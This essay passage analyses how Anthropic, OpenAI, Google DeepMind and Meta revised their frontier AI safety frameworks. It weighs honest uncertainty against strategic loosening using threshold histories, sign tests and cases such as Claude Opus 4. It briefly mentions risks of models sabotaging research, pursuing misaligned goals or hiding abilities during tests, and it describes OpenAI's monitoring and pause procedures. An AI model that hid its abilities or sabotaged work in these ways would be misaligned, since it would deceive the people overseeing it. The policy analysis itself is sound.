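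The argument about quality is stronger. In the same review, the company admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A company might learn more from good tests every six months than from bad ones every three. The revised policy also kept a modified form of the requirement to test after a fourfold increase in effective computing power. The change looks like a reasonable trade, though it loosens the policy in a way the 2023 text hadn't suggested.

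The sixfold margin allowed for growth during that fourfold interval. A test was supposed to trigger a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided triggering it could grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 6 / 4 = 1.5 short of danger. This gave the company time to test without accidentally training a dangerous model.

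But the guarantee depended on knowing where the dangerous level was. Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the margin, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Dropping the figure was honest in that the company stopped claiming a precision it didn't have. That lack of precision didn't justify less caution, since greater uncertainty is a reason for a larger margin.

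In the third change, Anthropic removed its deadline for filling in placeholders. In 2023 it left its higher safety levels mostly undefined, but it committed to define the tests for each level before it trained models at the level below. It removed that commitment on March 31, 2025, and first applied its third level of safeguards that May.

Anthropic said that capability thresholds don't "naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so one deadline for a whole level would add needless complexity. It promised to reconsider the full list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The explanation is plausible, and the same update defined some abilities that would need safeguards above the third level. But reconsidering a list is a much weaker commitment than completing a definition by a deadline, and Anthropic could have set a separate deadline for each threshold.

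### A threshold that keeps changing

Anthropic has redefined its threshold for automated AI research more often than any other. The main versions are below.

| Date | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or AI progress speeds up dramatically, to about a 1,000-fold gain in effective computing power in a year |
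| March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate thresholds |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same idea, but clearly about overall progress and not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or overall progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further |

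The 2024 figure came from rough estimates, although it looks exact. In that version, Anthropic multiplied yearly gains of 4.2 from computing power, 2.8 from better algorithms and 3 from improvements after training, which gives about 35. It called the last an informal estimate. Two years of such progress in one year would give 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. Squaring magnifies an error in any of the three gains. If the last gain were 2 instead of 3, the yearly figure would be about 24 and the threshold about 550.

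The removal of the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher is harder to explain by the difficulty of measurement alone. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached this threshold. Two weeks later, the rewritten policy no longer included it. Since then, the bar has been the ability to replace the company's whole research staff, which is much higher.

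This sequence fits the strategic reading well, but Anthropic may now have to examine sabotage earlier than before. The old threshold required the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals. The rewrite moved that subject to a different threshold, which covers models with enough access and ability to carry out serious sabotage. Anthropic must discuss this risk in its reports even if no model can replace a researcher. The strongest measures, such as ambitious security research, depend on the higher threshold.

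The July change addressed a hard case, in which AI tools only keep research from slowing down. Suppose AI research would have fallen to half its old pace without these tools, but continues at the old pace with them. The tools have then doubled the speed of research compared with a world without them, but progress hasn't accelerated. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, because the existing trend might just continue. That makes sense if the aim is to detect AI that improves itself ever faster, but it also means that AI could be doing a great deal of the research without meeting the threshold.

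If Anthropic narrowed the definition to avoid meeting it, this didn't work for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, a week after the change. In a November 10 filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. This is some evidence that the repeated redefinitions were real attempts to describe a difficult idea. The evidence would be stronger if meeting the threshold still committed Anthropic to everything in the right-hand column of its policy, which it now only recommends to the industry.

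### The reasons for the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic gave three main reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026: its tests had given ambiguous results about models, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the higher requirements would be very hard for one company to meet alone. The policy also states that nobody can yet say in detail which tests and safeguards future models will need.

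The first and last of these reasons are scientific, and they help explain why Anthropic replaced lists of controls with a general requirement for strong arguments. The company writes that specific lists for future levels had proved "overly rigid". This is a reason for less precise wording, at least about safeguards for abilities that don't exist yet.

The other two are about competition, or the lack of government action to restrain it. They explain why Anthropic no longer promises that it will reach an acceptable level of risk whatever its rivals do. Anthropic says so openly, calling this a collective action problem.

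The state of the science could have justified keeping the old promise while leaving the method open. The 2024 policy had nearly done this by asking for outcomes instead of specific measures. So the biggest loss of stringency came, by the company's own account, from competition. The honest-uncertainty reading doesn't explain that loss, because it is about what the policy's writers know. A purely strategic reading based on concealment doesn't explain it either, because the company announced both the change and the reason.

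The scientific and competitive reasons partly overlap, because ambiguous tests made the public case weak and so left the company without the help it had counted on from governments and rivals. This explains why acting alone became less attractive, but it doesn't show that the company couldn't say what acting alone would involve.

Anthropic also described an easier option that it had rejected. It hadn't defined its fourth and fifth safety levels, so it could have filled them with requirements that were easy to meet. This would have looked like planned work, and many outsiders might not have noticed how weak the new requirements were. Anthropic wrote that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Its decision to retreat openly instead is evidence of candour, and it drew considerable criticism.

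The timing is also consistent with the expectations argument. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful companies stop while others go ahead, had "not yet arisen" but looked likely, and it loosened the promise without waiting for that to happen. It's harder to tell when Anthropic first expected to loosen it. Karnofsky had been pushing for a change for about a year, during which readers of the policy still saw the old promise.

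GovAI's researchers think it is better for the company to be honest about constraints than to retain promises it won't keep. They also worry that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return.

Some rules in the rewrite could make later revisions go the other way. Anthropic says it will strive not to make a roadmap goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. In April 2026, after launching the security research projects it had promised, Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed goals for the projects. And if the company has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it must match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying its own models if necessary.

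The rule about competitors can be used to test whether competition was the real obstacle. Anthropic could also tighten its commitments voluntarily. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes new steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time", and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that they include a pause in general releases.

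### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, a beta version, in December 2023. It scored models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. After safeguards, a model had to score medium or below for OpenAI to release it, and high or below for OpenAI to develop it further.

The 2025 version removed the two lower levels. It allows OpenAI to release a model with High capability if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The old scores also took safeguards into account, so this is less of a change than it may seem. In both versions, OpenAI could release a very capable model once it judged that the safeguards worked. The new text states more openly that the model keeps its dangerous abilities and that safety depends on the protections around it.

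Other changes are easier to classify as loosening or tightening. OpenAI loosened the framework in three ways. It stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, leaving it to other policies. It dropped a commitment to run tests at every doubling of effective computing power, and it added the escape clause about rivals. It tightened the framework by defining its High and Critical thresholds more fully and introducing reports on whether its safeguards are good enough. The broad pattern resembles Anthropic's, with more description and reporting but fewer fixed demands. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework again, so this comparison may soon be out of date.

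Google DeepMind's record is more mixed, though later versions of its Frontier Safety Framework mostly became stricter. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. The February 2025 version dropped that schedule. It also warned that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. But it made the framework more precise by recommending a security level for each threshold, and it began to address models that might deceive their overseers.

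In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework and extended its safety reviews to some large internal uses of advanced models. By version 3.1, it had also added earlier triggers and higher security. The honest-uncertainty reading predicts revisions like these, because a company that is learning about a risk should sometimes find that its old text was too lax.

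OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added a closely related risk five months later. The two companies were looking at roughly the same evidence. Researchers can honestly disagree about how dangerous a persuasive model is, but these opposite decisions make it hard to argue that the science required either one.

Google DeepMind's tighter text is also limited evidence. The company can still make its measures depend on what others do, and stricter recommendations are easy to make when nobody has to follow them. Even so, the claim that commercial pressure loosens every framework doesn't fit the record.

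### A sign test

A sign test asks how surprising a lopsided count would be if each change were equally likely to go either way. For Anthropic's thresholds, tests and safeguards, the count was 9 loosenings out of 12. There are 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely sequences of 12 changes. The number with at least 9 loosenings is

220 + 66 + 12 + 1 = 299,

counting those with exactly 9, 10, 11 and 12. The probability is 299 / 4,096, or about 0.073. This is a one-sided test because the strategic reading specifically predicts loosening. A result this lopsided would therefore turn up by chance about once in 14 times, which is suggestive but misses the usual cutoff of 0.05.

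That figure depends heavily on how the reader codes the changes. Coding the disputed 2024 change to testing as looser, instead of unclear, would bring it below 0.05. One commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong post, objected that employees would now design tests on the fly and that a chief executive with a strong incentive to release models would judge the results. Another replied that the old policy hadn't fully specified its tests either, and that the chief executive would only approve or reject a case that a model was below a threshold.

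| Way of counting | Loosenings | One-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, tests and safeguards | 9 of 12 | 0.073 |
| The same, with the disputed testing change coded as looser | 10 of 13 | 0.046 |
| The same as the first row, but treating the roadmap as reporting | 9 of 11 | 0.033 |
| All changes with a clear direction | 11 of 18 | 0.24 |
| One overall direction for each version | 4 of 5 | 0.19 |

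A more serious problem is that the test treats linked changes as independent. Anthropic made five of the nine loosenings in October 2024, just after concluding that its policy needed more flexibility. The last row removes some of this double counting by counting each version once. Versions 2.0, 2.2, 3.0 and 3.4 were looser overall, version 3.2 was tighter, and the others had no clear direction. That leaves only five versions to count, too few to show much.

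The test also gives every change the same weight. Dropping the promise to reach acceptable risk regardless of what rivals do counts as one loosening, and so does lengthening the interval between tests. Weighting the changes by importance would probably show a stronger shift towards looser commitments.

The same counts give a likelihood ratio if we assume that each change has a 50% chance of being looser under the honest-uncertainty reading and a 75% chance under the strategic one. If the changes were independent, 9 out of 12 would favour the strategic reading by about 4.8 to 1. Counting each version once, 4 out of 5 favours it by only about 2.5 to 1. Motivated judgement and openly admitted competition would both produce much the same count as strategy, so even this modest ratio is mainly evidence that something other than new knowledge influenced the revisions.

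## Where the frameworks are precise and where they are not

Comparing passages within one document avoids some of the problems with comparing versions. The company adopted every passage at the same time, with the same knowledge and the same rivals, so a change in the evidence or in politics can't explain why one paragraph is precise and the next is vague.

If a framework is vague because of ignorance, the vague passages should be about matters that science hasn't settled, such as thresholds for abilities that no model has yet. A developer acting out of self-interest should be vague about promises that are burdensome to keep, including some that need no science, such as how many people work on safety, what they can spend, when they must finish, and who can stop a release.

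| | Cheap to promise exactly | Costly to promise exactly |
|---|---|---|
| **Little or no science needed** | Both readings predict exact wording | Honest uncertainty predicts exact wording, strategy predicts loose wording |
| **Science still open** | Honest uncertainty predicts loose wording, strategy gives no reason for it | Both readings predict loose wording |

Promises about dangerous models are usually both hard for a company to keep and scientifically uncertain, so vague wording in them is weak evidence of either strategy or honest uncertainty. Better evidence comes from promises that are hard to keep but don't depend on unsettled science, and from promises that are easy to keep but concern open scientific questions. Even these cases can't distinguish deliberate vagueness from judgement biased by self-interest.

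A promise is "costly" only to the extent that it adds a burden. A company that already guards its secrets day and night gives up almost nothing by promising to do so.

### Anthropic's deadlines and its "strong argument"

Anthropic's reporting commitments are very precise. It will publish a risk report every three to six months, describing its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication, and at least 200 employees will see the unredacted version. The board gets a quarterly update on complaints that the company has broken the policy. Anthropic can set these rules without answering any scientific questions, and they burden it fairly little, so both readings predict them.

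The rules for outside reviewers are a better test, because an independent reviewer can embarrass the company. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and everyone above them can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people can be related to, dating or living with anyone at the company. Reviewers can publish what they like, except confidential information. Anthropic also promises not to use employment agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. These promises are exact even though they could hurt the company, which counts in favour of the honest-uncertainty reading.

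However, they expose Anthropic to criticism without taking the decision away from it. Reviewers get the report up to a week after the board does, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their comments may arrive 37 days after the board gets it. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will normally have approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

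The wording is much looser about what Anthropic will do with a dangerous model. Its promise to delay when it is clearly ahead depends on a "strong argument" for safety. In situations that its commitments about competitors don't cover, it "would strongly consider pausing". A company could strongly consider pausing and then carry on, so it is hard to imagine how anyone could show that Anthropic had broken this promise.

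The vagueness of "strong argument" is easier to justify, because nobody can yet specify the tests and protections that future models will need. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good assessment, and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

Criminal courts use a vague standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it works tolerably well partly because the defendant doesn't decide whether the prosecution has met it. Anthropic could likewise have left "strong argument" undefined and named somebody else to judge it. That would mean giving up control, but it requires no knowledge of future models, so the current arrangement is harder to defend on the grounds that Anthropic doesn't know what those models will be like.

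Anthropic's policy requires approval from its board and trust when the risks from other companies' models play "a major role" in the case for going ahead, but it has no similar rule for other situations. Anthropic might reply that nobody is ready to review those decisions, and it does describe outside review as an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it. But its own board and trust could review them, as they already do in the first case.

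### Numbers joined to judgements

Anthropic does use numbers for automated AI research, one of the least settled subjects in the policy. One way to meet the threshold is for models to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as "within a factor of 5". If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would still count. The figure is cautious because models could meet the threshold before they were as cheap as the staff.

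The other way is for the pace of AI progress to double. Anthropic compares the pace with the rate it would expect and with the fastest rate it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models.

Both cases require a judgement as well as a number. The models must be cheap enough *and* able to do everything the researchers do. Progress must have doubled *and* automation must plausibly account for much of the change, in a way that suggests further acceleration. For OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, either of two conditions is enough. A model qualifies if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

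This small difference in logic decides who benefits from the number:

| | The number is reached | The number isn't reached |
|---|---|---|
| **Number and judgement** (Anthropic) | The company can still conclude that the model falls short | The model falls short |
| **Number or judgement** (OpenAI) | The model has crossed the threshold | The company can still conclude that it has crossed |

When a threshold joins an exact condition to a vague one with "and", showing that the exact condition isn't met is enough to clear the model, but showing that it is met doesn't oblige the company to act. OpenAI joins them with "or", so meeting the exact condition is enough to require action, though failing to meet it doesn't clear the model. This makes OpenAI's version more useful to somebody who wants to hold a company to its word. Both versions depend on figures that outsiders rarely see, such as the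 cost of running models internally or the time between model generations, so for now the numbers mainly help employees and auditors.

### OpenAI's thresholds and its safeguards

OpenAI describes dangers in much more detail than protection from them. For example, a model meets its High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. People could still disagree about whether a model meets this threshold, but they would be using the same definition.

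The standard for safeguards in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is still that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what this phrase means in practice in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework requires staff to list the ways a model could cause severe harm and match safeguards to each one, but it lets staff decide what counts as sufficient.

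In an appendix, OpenAI suggests measures such as the time it takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak, the share of attacks that monitors catch, and testers' success at creating accounts without being noticed. Each could have a numerical target, but OpenAI doesn't give one. It also requires monitors to stop misuse before it reaches "an unacceptable scale of harm", but doesn't say what scale that is.

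Part of this has a good, honest explanation, which is that it is easier to describe a danger than to know how much protection is enough. Suppose monitors catch 99% of attempts to misuse a model. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 10 would succeed, but with only 10 attempts, there is about a 10% chance that any would. Nobody knows how many attempts there will be, so a company can't easily say whether 99% is enough. OpenAI adds that many of the techniques in its appendix need further research.

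This explanation doesn't work for every measure. OpenAI could promise to fix a known jailbreak within three days, or to suspend the affected feature until it's fixed, without knowing how many attackers there are. The obstacle is mostly that it would have to pay for enough available staff and would occasionally annoy customers.

The framework is fairly concrete about security. OpenAI requires staff on call around the clock to respond to incidents, multi-factor authentication for employees, and regular outside audits. It relies on established industry standards and notes that standards specific to AI are still new. If the vagueness elsewhere reflects honest uncertainty, we would expect security commitments to be more concrete, since companies have much more experience protecting computer systems than protecting the public from AI. But OpenAI would want most of these protections anyway to keep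 rivals and criminals away from its models.

OpenAI is less definite about abilities that are hard to measure, which it puts in "research categories". These include a model hiding its abilities during tests and a model working for long periods without human direction. OpenAI will decide how the second ability should affect its governance "as this category matures". We would expect this vagueness if OpenAI doesn't yet know enough to be specific. But because OpenAI fully tracks only measurable risks, separating out these abilities also makes the rest of the document look more exact.

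A company can drop a risk from its framework even after writing a threshold for it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI for removing persuasion and quotes the old Critical threshold, which described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. That definition was broad, but no vaguer than some that OpenAI kept.

### Fixed and moving baselines

A threshold based on how much a model helps needs a baseline for comparison. For biology, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. In its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

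Setting a fixed baseline date required no scientific discovery, and it constrains the companies. If they compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, they could say that it added little risk, however dangerous it was. With a fixed date, similar releases from rivals don't lower a model's assessed risk. A company that wanted vague thresholds for strategic reasons would probably have avoided setting such a date.

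OpenAI considers its rivals again at a later stage, when it decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. Its advisory group then looks at the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what protections other developers seem to have. Unlike the fixed baseline that determines whether a model is High, this one can change, and it affects how much OpenAI has to do about a High model and therefore how much it has to spend.

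### Sorting the examples

Spending is probably the clearest example of a subject on which a precise commitment would be costly but need little science. Three companies treat it in nearly the same way, and none gives a number. Anthropic makes its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for "the allocation of sufficient resources". OpenAI leaves resourcing to its leadership, with additional work on safeguards "where necessary". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* requires the Chief AI Officer to ensure that the person running the risk process has sufficient people, money and computing power.

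A developer that doesn't know how much safety work future models will need could still commit to a minimum, such as last year's spending. Anthropic sets one for its filters against chemical and biological misuse, which must be at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers.

Here is how the main examples fit into the grid:

| | Cheap to promise exactly | Costly to promise exactly |
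|---|---|---|
| **Little or no science needed** | *Exact:* Anthropic's 200 readers, 30-day limit and reporting schedule. *Loose:* Meta will publish reports "in a timely manner" | *Exact:* Anthropic's rules for reviewers and staff agreements. *Loose or missing:* safety budgets, OpenAI's use of outside testers, a general veto for outsiders |
| **Science still open** | *Exact:* Anthropic's factor of 5 and doubled progress. *Loose:* OpenAI's research categories | *Exact:* OpenAI's halt at the Critical level. *Loose:* "strong argument", "strongly consider pausing", "sufficiently minimize" |

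The companies seem fairly willing to make exact promises that expose them to criticism, but much less willing to make ones that would hand over money or control. Ignorance alone doesn't explain this pattern well, because it can't account for the loose wording on budgets and outside testing, and Anthropic put numbers on a question that is still wide open. If simple self-interest explained everything, the rules for reviewers would be weaker and there would be no fixed baselines.

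OpenAI's commitment to halt development is precise, although honest uncertainty and strategic vagueness would both lead us to expect loose wording. The commitment may have seemed easy to make in April 2025, when OpenAI had no model at the capability level that would trigger it.

The classification is a matter of judgement. Someone who thinks good outside testers are scarce would see OpenAI's "when available and feasible" as an honest description of the market. Because the examples are a selection, counting the entries in each cell wouldn't prove much. The grid is most useful for spotting precise promises that a company could have made but didn't.

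OpenAI and Anthropic are also clear about who makes the final decision. Naming the decision-maker has a downside for the companies only if it takes power away from management, and in most cases it doesn't.

### Exact figures outside the framework

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) is precise about how the company monitors models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing, even though this work is expensive and scientifically difficult. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

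If OpenAI meets those targets, somebody will pause a suspicious run within about an hour. This gives the company an exact default rule for cases where it is still unsure. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as the earlier model Sol. Using a named model as the cutoff is a simple way to clarify the scope without first having to solve the problem of measuring danger.

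OpenAI also published an estimate that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. This weakens the claim that companies are always vague about expensive measures.

But these figures describe current practice, which OpenAI can change without revising its framework. In the same announcement, OpenAI says it is continuing to "invest aggressively" in alignment research but gives no amount. Axios reported, also without a figure, that OpenAI was increasing the computing power devoted to understanding how its systems reason.

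One explanation is that a company is willing to be exact when it can easily change its mind. Another is that OpenAI had only just worked out these procedures and wanted to test them before making them permanent. OpenAI says it will combine the new safeguards in its rewritten framework. If the time limits and the pause rule appear there as requirements, the second explanation will be much more plausible.

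### What twelve frameworks have in common

Close reading of a few documents can't show whether the pattern is general. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the study that distinguished adoption problems from innovation problems, gives a broader view by scoring twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. Stelling, Murray and colleagues adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

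The researchers also calculated that a company would score 51% if it adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion. Suppose there were only three criteria, and the best scores on them were 80%, 60% and 40%, each from a different company. The combined company would score the average, 60%, even if none of the three scored well overall.

This bears directly on the defence that nobody knows enough to promise more, because a commitment that a rival has already written must be possible to write. Stelling and colleagues likewise argue that one company's commitment is evidence against calling it impractical or premature. The gap differs a lot between subjects. The last column below shows how much of a typical company's shortfall from a perfect score its peers' existing practices would fill.

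| Subject | Median | Best practices combined | Shortfall filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 69% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 42% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 37% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% | 13% |

Even the combined company would do badly at analysing risks, which is what we should expect if the science is immature. But Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow from other industries on governance, which covers matters such as audits, board oversight and who makes decisions. Yet the typical company scored only 3 points higher on governance than on analysing risks. If ignorance were the main problem, the gap should have been much larger, because people understand governance better.

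Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. Companies can appoint an auditor without any new scientific knowledge, so these scores are probably the strongest evidence from the test that ignorance isn't the whole explanation.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The criteria for governance and risk analysis differ, so 20% on one may not mean quite the same as 17% on the other. The study scored what companies had written down, and some may have auditors or risk committees they don't mention in their frameworks. The scores also mix precision with stringency, because a company loses points both for leaving a commitment out and for wording it loosely. The benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, so other experts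 might set a different standard.

The 51% also doesn't show whether companies keep the commitments they write. A company that could easily adopt one rival's best practice may not be able to adopt every rival's as easily. It may also have an honest reason not to copy a rival's number if it thinks the number is spurious, as Anthropic came to think about its own sixfold safety margin.

The other 49% is not necessarily due to ignorance either, since it may include practices that every company avoids because they are unwelcome. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Choosing that limit is largely a decision about values, unlike measuring a risk, which is a scientific problem. Stelling and colleagues point out that a stated limit would make any later weakening visible, which gives the public a reason to want one and a company a reason to hesitate. Fear of bad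 publicity alone may explain the hesitation, because no company wants to announce how many deaths it considers acceptable.

Legal caution could have a similar effect. According to the study, California's law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. The law can't explain OpenAI's loose wording on safeguards, which OpenAI published in April 2025, before California passed it.

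The scores are about a year old. Anthropic and Meta have rewritten their frameworks since then, and OpenAI is rewriting its own, so the company rankings are less reliable than the general pattern.

### Meta's thresholds

The word "uniquely" made a threshold in Meta's old framework unclear. A model reached the threshold if it would "uniquely enable" somebody to carry out a catastrophic scenario. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, which wanted binding safety tests in the United States, asked whether a model would still count if another company's model or a small group of human experts could do the same.

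The group also objected that a model reached the threshold only if it had every ability a scenario required. A model with four of the five abilities needed for an attack wouldn't reach it, even if the model made the attack much easier. The framework covered only deliberate misuse, not what AI agents might do without an attacker directing them.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced a replacement framework in April and called it "more rigorous". The new framework adds loss of control to the catastrophic risks it covers. Its thresholds depend on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to any scenario Meta has identified. This test is stricter because a model can contribute to an attack without being the only thing that makes it possible.

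The new wording is only somewhat more precise. "Uniquely" was ambiguous because it could mean compared with other models, human experts or both. Its replacement, "substantially", is vague. Most people would agree that a model with four of the five abilities contributes substantially, but they might disagree about a model with one. Meta's introduction also defines some thresholds by how much "uplift" a model provides but, unlike OpenAI, doesn't name a date to compare it with, so the old question about rival models could arise again.

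Meta gives a scientific reason for leaving part of its framework open. It says it doesn't apply a fixed set of evaluations to every model because evaluating AI is still a young science and tests have to change as models improve. That is reasonable, though Meta could name a minimum set of tests and add to it.

Meta's document also leaves unclear, for reasons unrelated to science, whether the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a model for deployment alone. One passage gives the decision to the Chief AI Officer *or* the director, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Haste is a more likely explanation than strategy, because Meta gains little from the confusion and could remove it by changing a word.

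## What companies did when a model came near a threshold

Meta can leave it unclear who approves a dangerous model until it has one, but Anthropic and OpenAI have already had models at or near a threshold. In three episodes between May 2025 and September 2026, they had to apply the wording of their own commitments when doing so could be against their interests.

When a model comes near a threshold, we would expect an honest company to keep its promise or openly change it because of new evidence, and a strategic one to reinterpret it, change it quietly or decide that it doesn't apply.

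### Claude Opus 4 and the amended footnote

In May 2025 Anthropic had two sets of stronger protections for more dangerous models. The AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Deployment Standard protected against misuse, and the ASL-3 Security Standard protected against theft of the model's weights. A model needed them once it crossed certain capability thresholds, such as being able to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons.

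The policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well short of it. On May 22 the company released Claude Opus 4 with both standards in force. It could no longer rule out that the model could give this kind of help, though it hadn't determined that the model could.

This counts in favour of honesty, because Anthropic could easily have concluded that the model fell short of the threshold. It was unclear whether the model had reached it, and few outsiders could have contradicted the company. Anthropic instead accepted filters that sometimes block legitimate work in biology.

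The default rule probably helped, because Anthropic had decided who bore the burden of proof before it knew which model the rule would first apply to. Anthropic had also published non-binding plans for the ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, with four layers of protection against misuse and 17 kinds of security measure. Applying the safeguards seven months later must have taken much less work than starting from nothing.

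Anthropic's handling of the security standard looks worse. On May 14, eight days before the release, it amended a footnote about which thieves the standard had to stop. The old footnote explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders. The new one excludes all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting on their own.

Anthropic called this a minor revision. Whether it was minor depends on how good the company's security already was, which outsiders don't know. If Anthropic could already stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights, the amendment made no practical difference. If it couldn't, then without the amendment it would have had to delay Claude Opus 4, release it in violation of the policy, or argue that the standard had never covered skilled employees.

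The timing could be innocent. People read a rule most carefully just before they have to follow it, and Karnofsky recalls that staff disagreed about whether this one covered sophisticated employees with authorised access. Anthropic had to settle the question before it could say that it complied. It had also considered the danger from its own employees. Its 2024 plans included an insider threat programme, a rule that more than one person must authorise access to the weights, and simulated insider attacks.

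However, Anthropic had revised the policy six weeks earlier, on March 31, and had not changed the footnote. Its reason for the May amendment, that the risks didn't warrant the protection, would have been just as valid in March, and the obvious difference in May was that the standard was about to apply.

Suppose an honest company has a 70% chance of applying safeguards on suspicion alone and a strategic one has a 40% chance. Applying them then favours honesty by 0.7 / 0.4, or 1.75 to 1. Suppose also that an honest company has a 20% chance of narrowing a standard just before it applies and a strategic one has a 50% chance. Narrowing it then favours strategy by 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5 to 1. If the two observations are independent, together they favour strategy by only 2.5 / 1.75, or about 1.4 to 1, and slightly different guesses would reverse the result.

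Motivated judgement explains the combination more easily. Security staff who think a requirement is excessive will feel this most strongly when the requirement is about to delay a launch, and they can sincerely believe they are correcting a mistake.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the research threshold

Anthropic's next difficult case was AI R&D-4, its old threshold for a model able to replace an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had mitigated the risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals.

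On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, although it found the judgement uncomfortably subjective. The same day, it published the external version of the sabotage report it had promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 the previous November. On February 24, it replaced the whole policy, including the threshold.

The determination was convenient for Anthropic, as the strategic reading predicts. But it can't have saved the company much writing, because a sabotage report and an affirmative case cover much the same danger. The policy hadn't required the sabotage report, and publishing it gave outsiders something to criticise. A company trying only to avoid its obligations probably wouldn't have volunteered it.

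The report was still a weaker obligation than the affirmative case. The case required Anthropic to explain how it had mitigated the risks, whereas in a report it could describe a risk without explaining any mitigation. Anthropic had also promised the reports in a product launch rather than in its policy, so it could have dropped them without revising the policy.

The determination is harder to reconcile with what Anthropic had done in biology. In May 2025 it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, so it treated the model as if it had. In February 2026 it could still rule out a crossing, but only by relying on assessments it didn't fully trust. At some point a judgement becomes too subjective to rule anything out, and Anthropic never said where that point was. If it had, for example by requiring several reviewers to agree, outsiders could have compared the two decisions.

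The two-week gap looks worse than it probably was. Karnofsky had been pushing for a change for about a year, so Anthropic can't have rewritten its policy just because of Claude Opus 4.6. But the people making the determination very likely knew that a new policy was coming, and declaring a crossing would have triggered a requirement that was about to disappear. Anthropic could easily have said in its February 10 notice that it was about to replace the threshold, but it didn't.

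One improvement in the new policy is that its regular Risk Reports don't depend on a close judgment about whether one model has crossed a threshold. In April, Anthropic also clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. This clarification adds no new obligation, because no safety policy forbids a company to pause.

In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the current threshold, which is much more demanding than the earlier one. This fits Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside the company, since Anthropic had found that its model fell short while a crossing still imposed a binding duty, then announced a crossing after the strongest consequences had become recommendations. But AI models also improved a great deal in those nine months, and that alone could explain the different answers.

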